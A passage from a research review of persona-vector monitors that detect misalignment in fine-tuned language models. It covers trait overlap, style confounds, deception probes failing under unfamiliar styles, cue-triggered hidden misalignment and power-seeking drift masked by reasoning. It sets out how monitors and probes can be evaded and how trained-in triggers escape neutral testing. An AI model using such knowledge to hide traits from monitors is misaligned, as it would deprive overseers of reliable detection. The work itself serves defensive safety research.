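If the sycophancy vector is **s** = (1, 0) and the malice vector is **m** = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6 and the new malice vector is (0, 0.8). A purely sycophantic shift of (5, 0) raised the malice reading by 3 before the change and doesn't affect it afterwards. But a shift of 5 along the original malice vector, (3, 4), now raises the malice reading by 4 instead of 5, and it still raises the sycophancy reading by 3. The unchanged vector keeps the whole shared part, so the result depends on which vector researchers choose to change.

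In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the vectors for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, while those for extraversion and conscientiousness were almost perpendicular at 0.04. Making all five vectors perpendicular reduced the overlap but substantially weakened steering, so the team did it only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suspect that some traits share meaning that the model needs to write coherently.

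This drawback may matter less for a monitor, since a vector that steers poorly can still give good readings. But vectors that steer two traits separately may still give overlapping readings. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, yet steering toward nervousness affected nervousness much more than carelessness. With readings, a cosine of 0.60 between two vectors means that any shift along one raises the reading on the other by 0.60 times as much.

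Some of the overlap may come from the extraction method. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to fit directions for the Big Five personality traits and found them nearly perpendicular from the start. The directions worked well for detecting personality, but steering with them was unreliable and its effects depended strongly on context. That tradeoff is acceptable for a monitor, which only needs to detect traits.

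*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a direction for a combination of traits without assuming that the single-trait directions add up to it. This could help if a model that is both malicious and sycophantic differs from a malicious model with some sycophancy added. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of traits, and even seven traits form 21 pairs.

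### Reading several traits together

Researchers can also keep the overlapping vectors and correct for the overlap afterwards. If fine-tuning shifts activations by an amount $a_i$ along each trait vector, then the list of drifts is $\mathbf{D} = G\mathbf{a}$, where G again holds the cosines, and the amounts are

$$\mathbf{a} = G^{-1}\mathbf{D}$$

In the two-trait example, a purely sycophantic shift of 5 gives drifts of 5 for sycophancy and 3 for malice. The correction for malice is

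$$a_{\text{malice}} = \frac{3 - 0.6\cdot 5}{1 - 0.6^2} = 0$$

so the malice disappears, as it should. The price is more noise. An error of 0.5 in the malice drift becomes an error of 0.5/0.64, or about 0.8, in the corrected figure. If the cosine were 0.9, the same error would grow to about 2.6. The correction also assumes that the whole shift consists of traits on the list. If the model has changed in some other way that overlaps with the vectors, the formula will assign that change to the wrong traits.

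Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor accurately predicts misalignment in general, but it doesn't separate the traits or identify the one responsible. The regressor's reliance on a trait can't identify the responsible trait either. Honesty was the most useful trait in Mistral but ranked sixth of seven in Llama and Qwen, and sycophancy was among the three least useful in all of them.

Choosing fewer traits is risky for the same reason. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as using all seven traits. But the trio that looked safest on the calibration data (harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking) missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint in the test.

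### Persona coordinates

If fine-tuning moves a model between characters, it may make sense to measure its position among them directly. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama models answer questions as various personas. For deception, these included a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, with a whistleblower and a fact-checker as honest counterparts. For sycophancy, they included a yes-man and a flatterer, with a critic and a sceptic as opposites. The researchers averaged the activations for each persona and found the three main components along which the personas differed. They then trained probes on each response's coordinates along these three components instead of on its full activations.

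The main component clearly separated harmful from harmless personas, with the default assistant near the harmless ones. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained on the three coordinates worked better on a new dataset than one trained on full activations, but it sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. We would expect both results if the coordinates leave out quirks of a dataset that help a probe on that dataset but make it less accurate on others.

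Persona coordinates have a more serious drawback for separating traits. Mahadik and Skapars also combined the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one set of coordinates, which helped probes trained on one behaviour detect the other. That is useful for a general alarm, but a deception probe that also responds to flattery behaves like monitor B. A developer who wants to tell the two behaviours apart would need coordinates that separate the spin doctor from the flatterer, but the main component puts them on the same side.

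The evidence is also limited to Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and one of the sycophancy test sets had only 22 examples. The probes classified single responses, so the results don't show whether persona coordinates would give a strong diagonal on models fine-tuned toward different traits.

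## Separating a trait from the style that comes with it

A malice vector that does not respond to sycophancy can still respond to rudeness. Rudeness is harder to exclude because researchers build the vector from the answers of a model told to be evil, and those answers are often rude too.

### How style gets into the vector

Prompts that call for a trait often call for a style too. *Steering at the Source* lists its prompts for six personas. The hallucination prompts tell the model to be detailed and specific even if it has to invent facts, and the opposing prompts tell it to admit what it doesn't know, so the invented answers will tend to be longer and more confident than the honest ones. The prompts for a passionate assistant allow exclamation points and call for punchy sentences, while the opposing prompts call for a subdued, minimalist tone. The evil prompts don't prescribe a style, but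 they instruct the model to show hatred and cruelty, which it can do through its tone as well as its advice.

Strong steering can reveal the style carried by these vectors. When the researchers pushed models far along them, many of the incoherent answers had many words in capital letters and few line breaks. This was especially common for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, although no sycophancy prompt mentions capital letters.

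The extraction recipe doesn't distinguish a trait from a style. The traits in *The Assistant Axis* include "dramatic" and "acerbic". The researchers kept any trait whose opposing prompts produced a large enough difference in a judge's scores, so a manner of speaking can qualify as easily as a moral disposition.

The subtraction cancels only what is equally common on both sides. Let **t** be the direction of malice and **s** the direction of sneering, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose that all the evil answers are malicious and none of the kind ones are, and that a share $p^+$ of the evil answers and a share $p^-$ of the kind ones sneer. The persona vector is then

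$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{t} + (p^+ - p^-)\,\mathbf{s}$$

If 60% of the evil answers sneer and 10% of the kind ones do, **v** = **t** + 0.5**s**.

This vector has length √1.25, or about 1.118. Now take two fine-tuned models. One sneers more but is no more malicious, and its activations have shifted by 4**s**. The other is malicious but still polite, and its activations have shifted by 2**t**. Their drifts are

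$$\frac{4\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} = \frac{4\times 0.5}{1.118} = 1.79, \qquad \frac{2\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} = \frac{2\times 1}{1.118} = 1.79$$

No alarm threshold can separate these two models. If the researchers know **s**, they can subtract it from **v**, just as they would for two overlapping traits. That leaves **t**, and the drift along **t** is 0 for the sneering model and 2 for the malicious one.

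### The cost of removing style

In practice, researchers have to estimate the style direction, and a poor estimate can make the monitor miss a malicious model. Suppose they compare sneering answers with polite ones, but some of the sneering answers are also malicious, so their estimate points along **s** + 0.5**t**. Making **v** perpendicular to this estimate leaves 0.6**t** − 0.3**s**. The drift of the polite malicious model is still 1.79, but that of the sneering harmless model is now −1.79. A model that has become both malicious and sneering, shifting by 2**t** + 4**s**, has a drift of 0. Researchers should therefore have a judge check whether the answers they use to estimate a style also show the trait they want to keep.

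Even a perfect correction for style discards useful evidence if malicious models usually write in a sneering tone. There is some reason to expect this, since Beckmann and Butlin note that sarcastic directions appeared alongside the toxic one in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. For the model that has shifted by 2**t** + 4**s**, the original vector gives a drift of 3.58 and the corrected one gives 2. If drifts in harmless models had a standard deviation of 1 on either vector, this model would stand out more clearly on the original vector. The better vector therefore depends on which models the developer expects to encounter. A developer who measures malice and style separately doesn't have to choose between the vectors, and can see that a model has become ruder while still checking whether its malice reading has risen.

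Removing the style from some traits leaves little behind. *Steering at the Source* defines its passionate persona partly by vivid, enthusiastic language, so a passion vector without that language would measure almost nothing. Sycophancy is partly style, because lavish praise is largely a matter of wording but agreeing with a false claim is not. Removing style makes the most sense for malice, which people can express in almost any tone.

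### Three attention heads behind six personas

Some evidence suggests that different persona vectors share a source in the model. *Steering at the Source* traced the vectors for six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a defeatist one called "loser") to individual attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the residual stream.

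The researchers computed a separate persona vector from each head's output. If $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the vector for head i and **f** is their sum, the vector for the whole attention layer, then the head's contribution is

$$c_i = \mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}$$

These contributions add up to ‖**f**‖², so each one measures how much of the layer's persona vector comes from that head.

Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B contributed strongly to the vectors for all six personas, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking held when the researchers used cosines instead, so these heads didn't score highly just because their outputs were large. Steering any of the three heads strengthened the traits, although the most effective head varied by persona. The researchers also prompted Qwen to show a trait while switching off high-scoring heads, starting with these three. The trait scores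 fell sharply, but knowledge and coherence hardly changed. Switching off random heads had no such effect. The researchers called the three "style modulation heads".

Malice and humour have little in common, so a shared source suggests that their vectors may share something more general, such as a departure from the assistant's usual voice. This is plausible because every trait-showing prompt began by naming a character, as in "You are a Humorous assistant", while every contrasting prompt began with "You are a helpful assistant". All six vectors therefore partly capture the difference between a character and the default assistant. Fine-tuning that made a model funnier might then also raise its malice reading.

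But the shared heads don't prove that the vectors share a style, because one head can write in many directions. Suppose a head adds (1, 0) to the residual stream when the model is malicious and (0, 1) when it is joking. It could be the largest contributor to both vectors even though its two outputs are perpendicular. The contribution score compares a head's output only with the vector for the same persona. To find out whether the style is shared, researchers would have to compare what the heads write for malice with what they write for humour.

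Other results in the paper suggest that the harmful traits involve more than these heads. The researchers compared several places to add each vector by measuring how strong the trait could become while the text stayed coherent. For humour in Qwen, steering only the three heads gave an average trait score of 60.7, compared with 41.1 for the next best place. But for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama, adding the vector to the residual stream after the attention layer worked better than steering the heads. For hallucination, the average score was 56.3 with the residual stream and 38.5 with the heads. In Qwen, the researchers steered hallucination with three different heads in layer 19, because that layer had the strongest effect. Amplifying harmful personas through the heads also sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. The researchers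 conclude that harmful responses "are not just stylistic artifacts".

### Keeping the wording the same

Researchers can partly separate a trait from its style by controlling the text they extract the vector from. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) built vectors for the Big Five personality traits from 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. The paired sentences can still differ in tone, since an agreeable sentence will usually sound warmer than a disagreeable one.

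Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, went further and kept every word of the response the same. Nadaf generated each response once under a neutral system prompt, then passed it through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. The response's wording therefore couldn't explain any difference in the activations.

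Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sport, and found eight main directions that the domains shared. The same procedure gave eight directions for style, from contrasts such as formal and casual speech. If $\mathbf{p}_i$ are the persona directions and $\mathbf{s}_j$ the style directions, each set perpendicular and of length 1, their overlap is

$$O = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j)^2$$

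which is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are entirely perpendicular. The result was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona directions lay outside the style directions. But two random sets would overlap by only about 0.0016, so persona and style are clearly related.

An overlap of this size can make a sneering model look malicious, as it did with the example vector **t** + 0.5**s**, where style accounts for 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the squared length. An ordinary persona vector may contain even more style, because its two sets of answers also differ in wording.

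Keeping the words fixed may not completely remove the effect of style. A model told that the speaker is reckless may predict slang or bravado in the next sentence even while it processes neutral text, and its activations could reflect that prediction. The style directions also cover only the styles Nadaf varied. All the results come from one model and compare recklessness with caution, not malice with kindness.

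The persona directions also affect behaviour. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, though the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Removing random directions made no difference, which rules out a general disturbance as the explanation but doesn't show that the non-stylistic 82% was responsible.

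### Monitoring with style vectors

If a monitor were detecting style rather than traits, style vectors should work about as well as trait vectors. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by replacing the seven traits in their monitor with seven properties of style and content: verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. They extracted these vectors similarly and used the same random forest and 468 checkpoints. They also tried sets of seven random directions.

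| Directions in the monitor | Share of dangerous checkpoints missed | Number missed out of 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 4 |
| Seven style and concept directions | 36.9% | about 80 |
| Seven random directions, average of ten sets | 43.9% | about 95 |

The style vectors did only slightly better than random directions. This is good evidence against the simplest style explanation, that changes in formality, warmth or length account for most of the monitor's success.

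The test doesn't rule out a role for other styles, because the list has no direction for cruelty, sarcasm or theatrical menace, the styles most likely to accompany malice. It also measures only whether style is enough to detect danger, so the trait vectors could still contain some style. For example, the vector **t** + 0.5**s** would detect models that had become malicious better than a pure style vector would, but it would still raise a false alarm for a model that merely sneered. And the team ran this comparison on the seven-trait monitor, so it doesn't show how much of the single evil vector's 25.5% false positive rate comes from style.

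### Reckless and careful sports stories

Nghiem and colleagues ran a matched experiment to test the opposite risk, that harmless training will cause a false alarm. They started with a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. For each prompt, they had GPT-4o write another story in which the narrator took safety seriously. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 reckless stories and, separately, on the 1,000 careful stories for the same prompts. With three random seeds, this gave 24 runs and 312 checkpoints.

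They then applied the seven-trait monitor with its original calibration. The table compares the final models from the two kinds of training and gives the monitor's errors over all checkpoints.

| Model | Misaligned answers after reckless / careful stories | Drift after careful stories, as a share of drift after reckless ones | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
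| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0% | about 36% | 0 of 33 | 1 of 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% / 0% | 72% | 2 of 26 | 0 of 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.5% | 65% | 4 of 8 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0% | about 31% | 0 of 29 | 1 of 49 |

In Llama, careful stories caused almost three-quarters as much drift as reckless ones without causing any misalignment. An alarm based only on the size of the drift would have needed a carefully chosen threshold. The random forest handled these cases much better because it also used the pattern across the seven traits. For Llama, the misalignment rate it predicted after careful stories was 21% of the rate it predicted after reckless ones. Overall, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. All six checkpoints it missed had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, close to the 6% danger limit. However, it missed half of Qwen's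 few dangerous checkpoints, which is still a concern.

A linear monitor using the same seven readings did much worse. Ridge regression flagged 24.5% of the safe checkpoints, including all 45 in Mistral, and missed all eight dangerous ones in Qwen. But within each model it ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The readings contained the necessary information, but the threshold from the calibration data was wrong for these runs. This is relevant to a single persona vector with a fixed cutoff, which is also a linear monitor.

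The experiment controls for the topic and the prompts, but probably not for tone. A narrator who boasts about skipping the safety checks is likely to sound different from one who explains why they matter, so the monitor could be responding partly to the boastful tone. To test this, the researchers could ask GPT-4o to rewrite the reckless stories in the measured tone of a safety manual and to write careful stories in a boastful tone.

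### How detectors of deception learn the wrong cue

The closest systematic tests of unfamiliar styles are of deception detectors rather than persona vectors. Researchers train these classifiers to separate honest from deceptive answers, usually in prompted models rather than fine-tuned ones. But their training data often comes from opposed prompts, so they can pick up style in much the same way as persona vectors.

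In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had four sizes of Gemma 3 answer 1,000 factual questions, with instructions either to be honest or to give false answers. Kumar trained a probe for each model on the activations at the last token of the answer, then tested whether the probes could detect false answers when the model was also told to write in one of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic.

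| Size of Gemma 3 | AUROC in the usual style | Average AUROC in the eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

An almost perfect probe became useless in the largest model when the model responded in pirate speak. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe has learned.

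Kumar then trained new probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models on the original data plus answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. The varied training data clearly helped, but comparing these scores with the table overstates the benefit, because Kumar used a different layer of the 27-billion-parameter model for this experiment. At that layer, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the same unseen styles, so the fair estimate of the benefit is a rise from 0.921 to 0.983. The change of layer seems to have mattered more. Sarcasm remained the hardest unseen style for both models, with an AUROC of about 0.93 for the new probes.

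A probe that works across styles may still not detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie, and the original probes scored these examples as highly as real lies. Kumar concludes that these probes detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the answer is false, and that the style-varied probes may do the same more robustly. A persona vector could similarly reflect the evil prompts used to extract it. A fine-tuned model has no such prompt, so this would be more likely to lower its score than to produce a false positive.

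*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* looked for other cues that detectors misclassify as lying. One of its tests makes the true answer break a formatting rule. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the detector scores either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the rule. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier detectors performed well below chance, so they tended to classify the true but rule-breaking answer as the lie. A large dataset doesn't help if the honest answers in it are always the ones that follow instructions. A detector trained on almost 130,000 answers had an AUROC of only 0.032.

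The researchers fixed this by adding training examples in which the prompt called for a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer indicated honesty. The new detector passed the bracket test perfectly, as expected from its training. It also scored an AUROC of 0.976 on a harder test, in which true and false answers followed the same prompt to play a character such as a flat-earther. Some earlier detectors scored below 0.5 on that test.

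A detector can pass tests for known misleading cues and still be misled by one that nobody tested for. This happened with one earlier detector on Gemma 4 31B, which was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's tests for misleading cues but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

The same repair should be simpler for persona vectors. Researchers could ask for equal numbers of malicious and kind answers in each of several styles, such as polite, rude, formal and sarcastic. The shares $p^+$ and $p^-$ would then be equal for every style, and the style term in the formula would disappear. Researchers would have to check that the model followed both instructions, since it might not produce answers that are both malicious and warm. Kumar's results on sarcasm suggest that styles left out could still cause problems.

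### Four fine-tunes

The most informative test of a finished vector would use four fine-tuned models. Researchers would write four answers to each question in one set: malicious and rude, malicious and polite, harmless and rude, and harmless and polite. They would then fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each type of answer and measure how far each copy shifted along the malice vector.

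The table shows the expected drifts under different hypotheses, assuming that malicious answers shift the model by 2 along the malice direction and rude answers shift it by 4 along the rudeness direction. The last two rows use invented values.

| What raises the reading | Malicious, rude | Malicious, polite | Harmless, rude | Harmless, polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
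| Rudeness only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Malice plus half as much rudeness | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| A villain who is both malicious and rude | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any fine-tuning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first four hypotheses all predict a higher reading for the malicious, rude model than for the harmless, polite one, so comparing only those two models can't separate the hypotheses. Su and colleagues' comparison of evil answers with incorrect advice has this weakness. The important comparison is between the polite malicious model and the rude harmless one, and a useful malice monitor has to give the polite malicious model a clearly higher reading.

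The villain hypothesis needs all four models. It would be true if malice and rudeness together made the model adopt a character that neither produced alone. Researchers can test for this with the interaction

$$I = (D_{\text{malicious, rude}} - D_{\text{malicious, polite}}) - (D_{\text{harmless, rude}} - D_{\text{harmless, polite}})$$

which is 4 for the villain and 0 for every other row.

The test only works if the four models turn out as intended. A judge would have to score each one for malice and for rudeness, because training on polite malicious answers may produce less malice than training on rude ones, and training on rude harmless answers might make a model somewhat malicious. The researchers should also take the readings at the end of the prompt or on the same text for every model, so that a model's own rude answers don't raise them. Each fine-tune would need several random seeds,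 because Kaplan's readings varied so much between runs on the same data. A rudeness vector would be a useful check, since its reading should rise in both rude models.

No published study seems to have run this test with persona vectors. The closest is *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which put examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. It tested harmful and safe examples, each with a neutral framing and with one that encouraged the model to imitate them. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the test questions.

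| Topic of the examples | Harmful, neutral | Harmful, imitate | Safe, neutral | Safe, imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0% | 66.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Sport | 1.6% | 53.9% | 0% | 0% |
| False beliefs | 0.8% | 32.8% | 0% | 0% |

Harmful examples had almost no effect under the neutral framing, and the request to imitate the examples had no effect when they were safe. Nearly all the misalignment appeared when harmful examples were combined with the request to imitate them, as the villain hypothesis predicts for the four fine-tunes. The paper points out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same result, because a model told to imitate harmful examples should give harmful answers. The safe examples were also only about half as long as the harmful ones. Framing is also different from style, and the experiment measured behaviour, not activations, so the table doesn't show what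 a persona vector would have measured.

The fine-tuning version would not need new methods. Researchers could generate the answers as Su and colleagues did, with four prompts that each combine either malice or helpfulness with either rudeness or politeness.

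## Traits that do not show in ordinary answers

Researchers usually label a model by how it answers a fixed set of questions, and count any disagreement between the monitor and the label as an error by the monitor. This fails when a trait appears only under certain conditions. Some models misbehave only if the prompt contains a particular cue, so a monitor and a behavioural test can both miss the trait. In other models, the monitor's reading rises while the answers stay the same, which looks like a false alarm even though the monitor may be right.

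### A trait behind a cue

Su and colleagues trained models to show a trait only after a cue, such as the word "SUDO" or the phrase "persona: evil" at the start of the prompt. For each trait, they used 500 examples with the cue and an answer that showed the trait, and 500 with the same questions, no cue and an ordinary helpful answer. The two sets of prompts therefore differed only in the cue, which the answers never mentioned.

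Without the cue, both Llama and Qwen scored close to baseline on all three traits. With it, the score for the trained trait rose sharply while the others stayed low. In Qwen, readings on the evil vector also stayed near baseline without the cue and rose with it, and higher readings went with more strongly evil answers.

This is good evidence for the vector, because the model's weights are the same with and without the cue, so general effects of fine-tuning can't explain the difference. But the team took its readings from response tokens, so some of the rise comes from the villainous text itself. A cue like "persona: evil" might also raise the evil reading in a model not trained to respond to it. Running the starting model on the same cued prompts would show how much of the rise comes from the cue's wording.

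For a monitor that uses neutral prompts, the result is bad news. Drift is an average over the test prompts, so if a share q of them contain the cue,

$$D = (1-q)\,D_{\text{no cue}} + q\,D_{\text{cue}}$$

Suppose the drift is 0 without the cue and 5 with it. The monitor would report 0 on neutral prompts. Even if one of 115 prompts contained the cue, the average would be only 5/115, or about 0.04, which nobody would notice. Nghiem and colleagues say their results offer no guarantee against deliberately hidden triggers.

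An ordinary behavioural test would also miss the trait, so a study that used neutral prompts for both the test and the monitor would wrongly record the model as safe and the monitor as correct.

### Cues that nobody planted

Ordinary training can produce the same pattern by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data. With this instruction, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

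In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The cue that brings out a trait can be hard to guess from its meaning, and may even sound reassuring. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Developers use such prompts to stop a model from learning bad behaviour as its default. The trained model later gave misaligned answers under a system prompt that described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

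These results complicate the advice to mix unrelated text into the training data of test models, because mixing may confine the trait to prompts that resemble the harmful examples. A researcher who then finds low trait scores and low persona vector readings on neutral questions might wrongly conclude that the training had failed. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure activations, so what persona vectors would show in their models is unknown.

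One remedy is to take readings on prompts that share the topic or format of the training data, which may not need to contain the exact cue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a hidden behaviour that appeared when a user was obsessed with Harry Potter. An activation-based measure was about 6 standard deviations above its harmless baseline on prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession, and 5 above it on prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise. The training data had even included prompts close to the cue with ordinary answers. The measure isn't a persona vector, but the result suggests reporting readings separately for each group of prompts, because a single average would dilute the signal. With many groups, the alarm threshold has to be higher, since one group is more likely to stand out by chance.

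### When the reading moves and the answers do not

The reading rises without a change in the answers most clearly in the models that Kaplan trained on medical advice with a rising share of harmful answers. Kaplan also trained controls on only correct advice. Llama 3.1 8B answers directly, while Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step first, which an operator can switch off.

He first ran a null test to see how much his behavioural results would vary when nothing had changed, putting every question twice to each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On the questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but in both directions, so the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

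The table shows the results for Qwen. The first two rows give the percentage-point drop in how often the model declined resources or powers it did not need. The next two give the share of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions. The last row repeats the earlier power-seeking readings as percentages of the full change.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
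| Fall in declining, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in declining, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers behaved like the control. Kaplan ruled out a difference in self-interest of more than about 3 points, and a second training run gave a similar result. A judge's grades, from 1 to 7, showed no difference either, but 97% of the control's answers already had the top grade, which left little room to detect one. The model's power-seeking reading had made 71% of its full change. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model declined 30 points less often than the control.

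Llama, which has no reasoning phase, also changed at this dose. It declined 19 percentage points less often than its control when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, and 31 points less often when all were.

Kaplan took the readings at the end of the prompt, with reasoning off. The readings largely match the model's behaviour in that setting, but they do not match the answers it gave after reasoning. Kaplan therefore treats the readings as a measure of what the model learned, not as a prediction of what it will say after reasoning. Another reading at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, would help to explain the mismatch. If the shift had disappeared by then, the readings and the answers would match in both settings. If it were still there, the model would be giving ordinary answers despite a raised power-seeking reading.

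### What reasoning does to the answers

Brief reasoning removed most of the change. Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, usually before the model had finished, and made it answer. For the model trained on data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful, this reduced the drop in how often it declined from 21 points to 5. Allowing 4,096 tokens gave about the same result.

He then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless text, either a row of dots or one sentence about thinking carefully, repeated over and over. A separate run gave these falls in declining, in percentage points:

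| Before the answer | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| Repeated dots | 14.9 | 30.8 |
| Repeated sentence | 14.7 | 27.8 |
| The model's own reasoning, up to 256 tokens | 4.7 | 17.5 |

The meaningless text seemed to remove a third to a half as much of the change as real reasoning did. If so, part of the effect comes from having any text between the question and the answer. This is uncertain, because only one of the four comparisons between meaningless text and no text was statistically clear. Kaplan first tried meaningful filler, such as a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but abandoned it because most of the answers were then about the trip.

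Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a selfish plan and then concealing it. In the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, compared with 4 of 350 in the control. In the model trained only on harmful answers, the opposite combination was more common, with aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies. These counts are rough because he used a classifier that he had checked on answers but not on reasoning.

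Kaplan offers three possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Finally, the control also declined more often with reasoning on, which leaves less room for a difference between the models. However, this ceiling can't account for a gap of 30 points. Fine-tuning on the same advice with reasoning included would test the first explanation.

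Reasoning can make answers less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested unmodified Qwen3 models on harmful requests and found them generally less aligned with reasoning on. On one benchmark, the misalignment rate of the 32-billion-parameter model was 30.2% with reasoning and 4.5% without. Evaluators therefore have to test both settings, because switching reasoning off won't always expose more misalignment.

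Kaplan also placed 100 exchanges containing harmful medical advice in the prompt of the original Qwen, without fine-tuning it. The model's self-interest score did not change, but it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. He tested it only with reasoning on, so the experiment doesn't show whether its direct answers would have changed.

The study is small, covering two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters and mostly one training run per dose of harmful data. The estimate of where Qwen's reasoned answers changed is based on single runs at 90%, 95% and 99% harmful data, although these agree with each other. Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden some of the change. Training on a second topic, risky financial advice, made Llama decline 41 points less often. The effect on Qwen with reasoning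 on was only 6 points, and it was no longer statistically clear once he excluded replies that took no position.

A trait could also fail to show in a model's answers if the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Two judges rated Kaplan's questions at about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But the self-interest questions that looked most like a test showed no less change than the others, so recognising the test probably doesn't explain his results. He did not study models that hide a trait on purpose.

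### False alarm or hidden trait

Suppose a monitor flags Qwen after training on data that is three-quarters harmful advice, and the evaluator tests the model only with reasoning on. The evaluator will record a false positive, even though the model behaves worse with reasoning off, a setting operators use to save time and money.

However, anyone could defend any false alarm by claiming that the trait is there but the right test has not yet brought it out. If researchers accept this claim without further evidence, no result can count against the monitor. They shouldn't, because in Kaplan's control, correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and an alarm based on that shift would be false.

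The control refused fewer harmful requests than the starting model, but this doesn't show that the monitor was right. Complying with a harmful request isn't seeking power, and a large enough set of tests will nearly always find some change for the worse.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, warns that statistics alone can't show which test is right when the two disagree. It recommends reporting agreement with the older test rather than accuracy. By that standard, the evil vector's false positive rate of 25.5% is a rate of disagreement with a 72-question test of behaviour.

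*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods for judging tests without a perfect standard, reports that trying to fix the problem by re-examining only the cases where the two tests disagree gives biased estimates.

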